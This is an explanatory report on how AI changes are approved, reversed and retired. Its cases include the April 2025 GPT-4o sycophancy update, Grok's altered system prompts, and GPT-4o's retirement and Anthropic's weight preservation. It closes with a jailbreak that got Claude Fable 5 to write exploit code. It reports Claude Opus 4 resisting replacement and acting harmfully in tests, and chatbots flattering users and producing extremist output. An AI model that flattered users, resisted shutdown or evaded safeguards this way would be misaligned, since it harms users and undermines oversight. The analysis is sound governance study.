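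Other plans are too ambitious to check. At a meeting reported by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, an FDA official said that some companies "shoot for the moon" and even try to modify a device's intended use. The number of possible versions also doubles with each independent change, so five changes allow 2^5 = 32 versions of a device, and a reviewer can't examine test results for versions that don't exist yet. A plan that is too broad seems worse than one that is too narrow, because it lets a company release changes that nobody has properly examined rather than just wasting some effort.

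Acceptance tests can also miss harm to small groups. In the CT example, suppose that 20 of the 500 test scans with bleeding come from patients with an unusual skull shape, and that the model's sensitivity for them falls from 94% to 70%. Overall sensitivity falls by only about one point, which is within the limits. Testing those patients separately may still miss the drop, because with 20 scans and a true sensitivity of 70%, the model has about a 24% chance of finding at least 16 bleeds, or 80%. The company would need many more scans from such patients to be confident in the result.

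In its guidance, the FDA asks companies which high-risk subgroups they will evaluate, but outsiders often can't check the answer. Only 73 of the 168 public summaries for devices authorised in 2024 reported patients' sex, and 26 reported race or ethnicity. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had reported clinical studies. One of those studies gave results by sex and two by age. Companies may have run more tests than they published, but doctors choosing a device can't assume they did.

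### Why a general-purpose model is harder to approve in advance

Approving retraining in advance depends on the device having a stated purpose. The IMDRF limits plans to changes within a device's original intended use, and the acceptance tests are based on that use. The CT software is made for one task, so its makers know which patients to include and which errors to count. A chatbot's users decide what to do with it and find new uses after its release, so no developer could write an acceptance limit for every use or collect test data that represents them all.

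Because of catastrophic forgetting, a developer could also retrain a chatbot to be more careful about medicines, test its answers about medicines thoroughly, and still make it worse at explaining a tenancy agreement. The CT company has a smaller version of this problem when it adds a scanner, but it knows which old scanners to retest its model on.

Governments can sometimes order a general-purpose model withdrawn, but to approve its next version in advance, they would have to define what counts as acceptable. An outside body might be able to do this for a narrow change, such as retraining a model to answer questions about medicines, by fixing limits for those answers and for a list of other abilities. Developers could adopt some of the method without a regulator by setting the limits before training, keeping the test questions from the engineers and comparing each new version with the original.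 None of these measures would reveal damage to an ability that nobody had thought to test.

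## Chatbot changes reversed in 2025: the GPT-4o update and Grok's instructions

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. None of OpenAI's release tests covered this fault. Some employees who tried the update beforehand thought it seemed wrong, but OpenAI released it and had to reverse it within days. Elon Musk's company xAI also had to reverse changes to its chatbot, Grok, in May and July. The fault in GPT-4o was mainly in the model's weights, while the faults in Grok were in its written instructions.

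### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI explained the fault twice. In a brief post on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a much fuller account on 2 May. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, remembered facts about the user and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

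An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose training compares two answers to a poor business plan. On the main signal, a frank answer scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. On user approval, the frank answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

frank: 0.8 − 0.3w
flattering: 0.5 + 0.4w.

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once w exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Suppose w starts at zero and two changes each add 0.25 to it. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.6. With both, w is 0.5 and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.7 to 0.65. Engineers who tested each change separately would miss this reversal. OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for flattery.

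### The warning before release

OpenAI ran automated tests of the new model's abilities, safety tests, a trial with a small number of users, and what it calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behavior. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block releases.

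The GPT-4o update did well in automated tests, and the users in the trial liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI made many candidate versions of the GPT-4o update and tested a handful on users. The favourite, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

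The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. If they are right, the decision-makers had a fairly precise description of the fault, and OpenAI's account understates how specific the warning was.

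A larger user trial probably wouldn't have helped. Google's canary releases work because failed requests count against the new version, but OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers and came back, and flattery can improve both figures. More users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The testers needed only the power to delay the update while somebody checked their complaint. There is a reasonable argument against letting a few testers stop a launch outright, since their judgment is subjective and OpenAI hasn't published how often similar unease turned out to be groundless. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points to publicly available sets of test questions. A delay of a week or two would have done OpenAI little harm, since users already had a working version, and the results of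 the check could well have changed its decision.

### Who decided to launch

The rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the team led by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Turley was overseeing the update, but that doesn't establish that he approved its launch. OpenAI's accounts use "we" throughout, and Georgetown Law lists the approval process and who was accountable for it among its unanswered questions. It is also unclear whether anyone outside the product team had to approve the release.

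In Fama and Jensen's terms, the public record shows who managed the decision but not who ratified it. The Model Behavior team had some of the best information about the model's manner but could only advise. Its advice reached the people deciding, but a low score from the team didn't stop the launch.

### Five days in April

OpenAI gives days rather than exact times:

- On Thursday 24 April it began sending the update to users, and by Friday 25 April everyone had it.
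- Staff watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended.
- Late on Sunday night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
- On Monday 28 April they began the full rollback.
- On Tuesday 29 April the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day.

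OpenAI applied the first remedy roughly three days after the first release and took about one more day to move everyone back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company had decided by Sunday to revert, and that its teams met on Monday to work out the cause. Google's engineers recommend this order of reverting first and then looking for the cause. OpenAI hasn't named the person who ordered either remedy.

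The prompt change was a stopgap. The Decoder (2025) cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who explained that instructions alone can't remove sycophancy once training has built it into a model's weights. The original instructions may also have contributed to the sycophancy. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

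The rollback also left users with a flawed model. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and Altman had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and programming. A still older version might have flattered people less. Whoever chose GG therefore made a second release decision, with its own trade-off between ability and behaviour, although the public saw only a reversal.

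OpenAI couldn't take back the answers people had received. Users reported that ChatGPT had endorsed decisions to stop taking medication, and one said it had called him a divine messenger after an hour of conversation. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI told the people who received such answers that the model had been at fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't tie these cases to the April update, and ChatGPT remained too agreeable for months after the rollback.

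### What can now block a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It didn't say who would decide whether to block a launch. If the executive who wants the launch makes that decision, the new rule may change little.

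GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models that October. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory also found a significant improvement in simulated crises.

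This is evidence about the model, but only weak evidence about the right to block a launch, because OpenAI could have made the model less flattering through better training without changing how it made launch decisions. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

Commercial pressure returned in October 2025, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That doesn't mean OpenAI broke its promise, but keeping it would again require the company to give a tester's unease more weight than a measure of growth.

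### Grok's instructions in February and May

xAI had trouble with its system prompt before the better-known incidents. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, who blamed an employee for changing the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The company removed the instruction once people pointed it out. The Decoder (2025) reports that reviewers missed the change before a larger update went out, so some kind of review may have existed, but it didn't work.

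On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on X, Musk's social network, even when users had asked about baseball salaries or business software. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. That person bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes, but the company didn't name them or explain how they did it. Grok's replies blamed a rogue employee, but they are poor evidence of what happened inside xAI.

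xAI gave no time for the reversal either. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that somebody deleted many of them. xAI took longer to explain itself, and ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that outsiders could examine every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers day and night to catch what automated systems missed.

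### Sixteen hours in July

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that prepares requests for Grok on X. The update reactivated old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use, and the software added them to those requests. Knight Capital's router had similarly run a function that the firm had abandoned years before.

Grok went on to praise Hitler, call itself "MechaHitler" and give users directions for breaking into a named man's house and assaulting him. Members of Congress from both parties wrote that it repeated a single antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour (Rosen, Lankford, Goldman and colleagues, 2025, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*).

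*Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, carries xAI's explanation in full. According to the page, staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate at once, but did not switch Grok off on X until about 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. By then, the fault had been active for a little over 16 hours. Staff could have disabled the replies first and investigated afterwards. The shutdown was fairly narrow, since no other service that used Grok's models had to stop.

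The promised monitoring doesn't seem to have helped much. A team watching Grok's answers day and night should have had a chance to catch the fault before morning, but xAI's explanation doesn't mention such a team.

xAI ran experiments to find which of the old instructions had done the damage. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the lines it blamed. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Together they led Grok to imitate extremist posts instead of refusing to join in.

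This explanation may be incomplete. In June, Musk had complained about one of Grok's answers on political violence and said he was working on it. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) found that on 6 July xAI had published a new instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed it on the night of 8 July. xAI had added the instruction deliberately, but didn't mention it when explaining the fault. Outsiders can't tell whether it made the replies worse or had no effect, because xAI described its experiments without publishing the results.

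In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told a group of lawmakers that the fault was "a bug, plain and simple". Jewish Insider, which obtained her letter, reports that xAI had not altered the model's weights, training data or fine-tuning. xAI deleted the old instructions, retested Grok on the posts that had provoked the replies, and added more checks before release. It hasn't said who approved Grok's return to X. The company also removed offensive posts, but people had already read them. Will Stancil, whose house Grok had discussed, counted hundreds of posts about attacking him.

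### Why the checks promised in May were not enough

Rosen and colleagues asked xAI which of the checks promised in May it had put in place. Even if all of them were working, they might have missed the July fault. They were meant to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, but in July a change to other code altered the instructions Grok received without anyone editing the prompt.

Publishing the prompts didn't reveal the fault either. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line about political correctness never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended publishing each one automatically when it went into use. Publication was still useful in mid-July, when xAI changed Grok 4's prompt again, partly because the model had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI published the edit,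 so Willison (2025) could examine the new wording.

A better check would compare the complete text the model receives with the approved text and block the release if they differ. This is equivalent to having a second technician check Knight's eight servers. It would catch changes made by an employee who bypassed the review or by a program that added old instructions, but it wouldn't catch a bad instruction that had been approved.

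### Do reversible controls need approval?

OpenAI had several layers of review, and one produced a correct warning, but the people who gave it couldn't block the launch. Another committee would have made no difference if it had relied on the same user trials. At xAI, by contrast, a change could reach the public without an effective second check, at least in February and May.

A system prompt is among the easiest parts of a chatbot to restore, which is a reason to let engineers change it freely and review the results later. Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation supports this when the loss before the review is small, but on a public chatbot it may not be. The harm from a bad instruction depends on how long it stays in use and what the model does in that time, and restoring the old text limits only future harm. Grok's replies in July were among the worst that any major chatbot has produced,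 even though its weights never changed that month.

Acting without approval can still be justified in an emergency. OpenAI's prompt change reduced the flattery on Sunday night, before the rollback began. It isn't public whether anyone had to approve the change, but waiting for a committee meeting on Monday would have exposed users to the worst behaviour for longer.

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how much harm the existing version is doing. Let q be the probability that a proposed change is bad, c the chance that a reviewer catches it, and H the harm it would otherwise do. If review takes d hours and the existing version does harm at a rate of h an hour, which the change would stop, review is worthwhile when

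q·c·H > h·d.

Suppose 2% of changes are bad, a reviewer catches half of those, and a bad change does 10 units of harm an hour for 16 hours. A review then prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 160 = 1.6 units of harm on average. If it takes half an hour, it is worthwhile as long as the existing version does less than 3.2 units of harm an hour. For most routine changes to wording or style, the existing version would do much less harm than that. In an emergency where the model is doing 10 units of harm an hour, the delay would allow 5 units of harm, so an engineer should make the change first and have somebody check it immediately afterwards.

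The formula assumes that the change would work. New instructions written in a hurry may fail to stop the harm or may add to it, and a bad change is probably more likely at three in the morning. Disabling the bot or restoring a recently tested prompt is safer, because nobody has to guess how the model will respond to new wording.

Developers should require approval for instructions that restrict a model as well as for those that let it do more. The February instruction restricted Grok by telling it to disregard certain sources, and this biased its answers in favour of xAI's owner. A second reader should have seen that in a minute or two. A developer could let any engineer on duty switch off the chatbot or restore a tested prompt, but require a second person to approve new wording before it reaches users. The software that installs the prompt should enforce this, because xAI already had a review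 process in May and somebody bypassed it.

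## Retiring a model: GPT-4o and Anthropic's promise to keep weights

After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI returned them to an earlier version. In August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, brought it back within days, and retired it six months later. A retirement is seldom urgent, so a developer has time to warn users, hear objections and decide what to keep. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users almost no warning of the first removal and 15 days' warning of the second. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its retired models, but it has not promised to keep the models available.

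### Why developers retire models

An old model with few users can cost more per user to serve than a popular new one. In an invented example, each model needs at least 20 servers available at all times, and each server can handle 1,000 users at once. A new model with 200,000 simultaneous users needs 200 servers. An old model with 2,000 users still needs 20, or one for every 100 users, so each user costs ten times as much. A minimum like this would help explain why Anthropic's costs grow with the number of models it serves. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a schedule for programmers, the company retires models to make room for new ones.

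Old models also take up staff time. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists user support, evaluation and safety monitoring among the burdens of offering an extra model. Engineers who write a new filter, for example, have to test it on every model still in service.

Cost alone doesn't determine when a company retires a model. *OpenAI Replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 Family Plus o3 and o4-mini* reports that GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest and most costly model when the company scheduled it for removal. Yet paying ChatGPT users could still choose it in May 2026, when OpenAI gave them 30 days' notice of its retirement, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*.

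A developer may also want to move users to a successor because it is safer. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If OpenAI was right, keeping GPT-4o available exposed some users to a fault that the company knew how to reduce.

### August 2025: removed and restored

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of people posted petitions and complaints within hours. A student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, Altman acknowledged the complaints and OpenAI let paying users choose GPT-4o again.

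OpenAI could restore the model quickly because it had never stopped running it. Programmers could still use GPT-4o through the *API*, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had introduced one of the API versions, chatgpt-4o-latest, as matching the version in ChatGPT. The company therefore had the weights, working software and computers already set up for the model. If it had kept only the weights, engineers would first have had to set up the software and computers again, and if it had deleted the weights, it could not have restored GPT-4o.

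In September 2025, after OpenAI had restored access to GPT-4o, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This may have protected some vulnerable people, but it also meant that users who had campaigned for GPT-4o could lose it in the conversations where they valued it most.

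### February 2026: retired with 15 days' notice

After the first removal, Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Some users had told the company in August that they needed more time to move their work to another model. They got six more months of access, but only two weeks' notice of the final date.

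OpenAI gave two reasons for acting then. Its newer models had gained the personality settings and support for creative work that people had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't cite safety as a reason.

The 0.1% would mean 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users, so if the figure covers everyone who used ChatGPT, the share was higher among people who could choose the model. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those paying. A low figure is still a fair reason to retire a model, since most people had switched to other models, but it doesn't measure how much the remaining users would lose.

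Different customers lost GPT-4o at different times:

- On 13 February it left ChatGPT for individual users. Their old conversations remained, but newer models now answered in them.
- On 17 February OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API.
- Until 3 April, business and education customers could still use it in custom chatbots they had built, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.
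- Older, dated versions remained in the API. Wu found that the newest was from November 2024, because OpenAI had never published a dated copy of the later version.

A programmer could thus still use a model called GPT-4o, but not the version that many of the protesters had been talking to.

### Who protested, and why

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work (6% did both). Lai concludes that losing the choice of model helped turn private disappointment into a shared protest about rights. Lai bases this on a link between certain words in the posts, which doesn't establish what caused the protest.

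Wu collected 61,846 posts from the same hashtag over eight months. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% called for access to the model. Only 12% called for a fairer transition, such as longer notice, and about 1% for compensation.

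Neither study shows what most of GPT-4o's users thought. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who post under a hashtag demanding that a model be kept probably care about its removal. Wu also used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts. Wu compared its coding of reasons with one human's on a sample of 200 posts but hadn't yet run the same checks on its coding of demands, so the gap between 46% and 42% could easily disappear.

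*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety in several GPT models, suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost abilities. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety problem. On this view, a developer that restores a model because of protests may be keeping a fault it should correct.

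This is a serious reason not to decide retirements by counting complaints, but it doesn't justify ignoring them. People also protest when they lose a tool that worked well, and one of the users Lai quotes used GPT-4o in a creative business. Even if someone's attachment to a model is unhealthy, retiring the model on a fixed date with two weeks' warning may not be the safest way to help them.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

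When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it prolonged the use of a model that several families blame for a death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company on 26 August 2025. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises their claim that GPT-4o was defectively designed, made their son dependent on it and encouraged him to kill himself. Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced seven more suits that November. By June 2026 OpenAI faced at least 18 related cases in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. The state of Florida also sued on 1 June, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general announced on 14 October. OpenAI contests these allegations.

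Retiring a model doesn't necessarily remove the features that people complain about. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose, allege that GPT-4o advised him on combining drugs. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) lists five design features that their complaint calls dangerous. One is flattery, which comes largely from the model's weights. Another is ChatGPT's memory of personal details, which is part of the surrounding product, so OpenAI could keep it when it changes the model. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that OpenAI told the New York Times Nelson had used a version "that is no longer available". Removing that version affects future harm from GPT-4o, but not who is responsible for past harm.

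Nelson's parents also want a court to pause ChatGPT Health, a separate service for medical questions, until independent experts certify it as safe. The court would then have the power to restrict the service, and OpenAI would need the experts' approval to restore it.

Another case shows a danger in long notice periods. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned how she would reduce her medicine to zero over 25 days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that she took her last dose on about 10 February 2026 and died on 12 February, the day before GPT-4o left ChatGPT. If the complaint is right, much of the plan fell within the 15-day notice period.

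Notice gives people who rely on a model time to adapt, but it also keeps the model available to anyone it is harming. A developer can reduce this conflict by restricting dangerous uses immediately and giving long notice before ending the others. A filter on advice about stopping prescribed medicines would hardly have affected someone who used GPT-4o to write stories.

### What Anthropic promised

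Anthropic published its commitments on retired models on 4 November 2025. It promised to keep the weights of released models and of future models that it uses extensively inside the company. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use when retiring it, record any preferences about future models, and store the results with the weights. It did not promise to act on those preferences.

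Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retirement:

- *Safety.* In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement when it had the chance, and took harmful actions when the test left it no other way to avoid being shut down.
- *Users.* Some people find a particular model especially useful or appealing, even when a newer one is more capable.
- *Research.* Scientists can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
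- *Model welfare.* Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative of the four.

The company tried out the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it. The model's answers about retirement were generally neutral, but they included requests for a standard interview process and for more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a trial support page for those users.

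Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic kept it available to paying users and gave it a newsletter. Its interview answers had mentioned an interest in sharing reflections outside conversations with users, and the company suggested a blog. Staff planned to read each weekly essay before posting it, but not to edit it, and to block one only for a strong reason.

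Anthropic made no promise to do the same for other models. According to its schedule in early December 2026, it retired seven more that year, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Requests to retired models normally fail, although Anthropic hopes to make past models public again at some point.

### Keeping the weights, the ability to run the model, and access

Stored weights are files, and to run the model a developer also needs compatible software, suitable chips and engineers who know how to set it up. Users also need permission to access the model. A promise to provide one of these things doesn't guarantee the others.

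| Model | Are the weights kept? | Can the developer run it? | Who has access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o just after its removal in August 2025 | Yes | Yes, it was running in the API | Programmers, then paying ChatGPT users again |
| The last ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, after 3 April 2026 | OpenAI's retirement notice made no promise | Not public | Nobody through ChatGPT or the API |
| Claude Opus 3 after January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Paying users, and programmers on request |
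| Claude Sonnet 4.5 after November 2026 | Yes, by Anthropic's promise | Probably, but Anthropic hasn't promised it | Nobody through Anthropic's own API |

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed Anthropic's commitments as going beyond anything he had seen from other developers, but he also asked for practical ways to preserve some access to retired models. Readers of the post on the forum LessWrong disagreed about what that would cost. One noted that OpenAI offers around a hundred models through its API, which suggests that at least one company can afford to serve many models. This doesn't show that Anthropic could afford to do the same, because the two companies may differ in computing capacity and in the size of their old models.

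Another reader proposed restarting old models occasionally to satisfy their apparent wish to continue. A different reader thought this would need little computing power unless reinstalling the old software was difficult. That possible difficulty is the best argument for the proposal, because software and chips change, and a company that never restarts a stored model may find years later that it can't. A yearly test would reveal the problem while engineers who remember the system are still there to fix it.

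Researchers have a strong claim to some access to retired models, because they can't repeat an experiment without the model they used. If OpenAI retired GPT-4o mini, for example, other researchers could still classify the 61,846 posts in Wu's study with a newer model, but they couldn't tell whether a different result came from Wu's method or from the change of model. People who talk to a model every day need it running all the time, but researchers could manage with slow, occasional access, which would cost far less than a public service.

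### The risk of theft

Someone might steal stored weights, and the risk adds up over time. If thieves had a 0.5% chance each year of taking a particular model, the chance over 20 years would be 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. Anthropic's promise makes no exception for a model whose abilities would make it especially dangerous if stolen.

For most models, though, the harm from a theft probably falls over time as newer models overtake them. A developer can also keep the weights encrypted on machines with no network connection, which would make theft harder and a return to service slower. For a model that few people need, this kind of storage seems better than deletion, which would end research on the model and prevent the developer from bringing it back later. The case for deletion is strongest when a model could help someone cause mass harm and would remain useful for that purpose for many years.

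### Should a model's stated preferences count?

There are good reasons to distrust what a model says in a retirement interview. Anthropic acknowledges that the setting can bias the model's answers. The company also wants to train its models to respond more positively to being replaced. If that training works, a model would answer calmly whether or not it had anything to lose. Anthropic also proposed the blog for Opus 3 and the model agreed, so its agreement may not show that it wanted one.

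Anthropic's main reasons for the interviews are that they require few resources and that nobody knows whether models have interests. These reasons justify recording a model's answers but wouldn't justify keeping a harmful model in service because of what it said about itself, and Anthropic hasn't given any model a veto.

If a model tends to act badly when it faces permanent replacement, a credible promise to keep its weights might make it less likely to resist. This safety argument doesn't depend on whether models have feelings. It is plausible, but Anthropic's announcement included no test of whether the promise changes how models behave. Researchers could test this by running the same fictional scenarios with and without information about the promise.

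### How much notice developers give

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, compared the policies of three developers for programmers who build on their models.

| Service | Stated notice | Recent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 3: 189 days; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days |
| OpenAI API | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | chatbot-building tool called the Assistants API: one year |
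| Google's Gemini API | An "earliest" shutdown date, or at least two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: moved from 31 March to 1 June 2026 |
| ChatGPT | "Plenty", in Altman's promise about GPT-4o | GPT-4o: 15 days; GPT-4.5: 30 days; o3: 90 days |

Anthropic gave about six months' notice for several models in early and mid-2025, but only 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025. It partly makes up for the shorter notice by publishing a date before which it won't retire each current model, usually a year after release.

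To find out what notice achieves, Kim searched the public code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved programs off retired models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the model had shut down. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models and 66% for OpenAI's, but only 13% for the Assistants API, with its year of notice. Kim's main model implies that

odds of a late change ∝ (days of notice)^(−1.36).

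If 85% of programmers are late with 60 days' notice, the formula predicts that about 69% will be late with 120 days, 56% with 180 and 33% with a year. These predictions are rough. Even with 183 days' notice, 97% of the changes away from one OpenAI preview model were late. The Assistants API may also be unusual, because moving off it meant rewriting a program, which encourages people to plan. A late change doesn't always mean that something broke, since human reviewers classed only 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to a working product.

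Even so, 60 days' notice is evidently too short for many small projects. Some programmers learned of a retirement only when their software failed, so Kim suggests putting warnings in the model's replies to programs as well as in e-mails. Model developers have little commercial reason to do more, because only 8% of the changes that named a new model switched to another company's model.

### Who decides

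None of these developers names the person who approves a retirement. OpenAI signed its GPT-4o notice "OpenAI" and wrote "we" throughout, and Anthropic does the same. Altman announced GPT-4o's return and made the promise about notice. This suggests that the chief executive could overrule the removal, but it doesn't show who had ordered it or who chose to give 15 days' notice.

Some large customers have a limited say. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, companies and universities on certain plans can switch some older models back on for a transition period. Individual subscribers could only protest, which changed OpenAI's decision in August but not in February.

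Amazon and Google sell Claude through their cloud services, and on some of these services they, rather than Anthropic, set the retirement dates. A business could therefore lose access to a Claude model through Anthropic but still use it through Amazon.

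## Governments ordering a model withdrawn: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chooses when to retire its older models, but in June 2026 the US government made it withdraw its two newest, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known time the US had used export controls on a particular AI model. Both models were back within three weeks, though only some organisations could use Mythos 5 at first.

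### The release and the warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that block many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

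The government knew about the release, and its testers had helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards beforehand. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claims it had explicit approval. A source close to the company said only that officials had been notified several times and did not object. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) points out that the order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

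Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Using the jailbreak, Amazon got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Jassy stressed he was worried about every leading model, including those from other companies.

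### Friday 12 June

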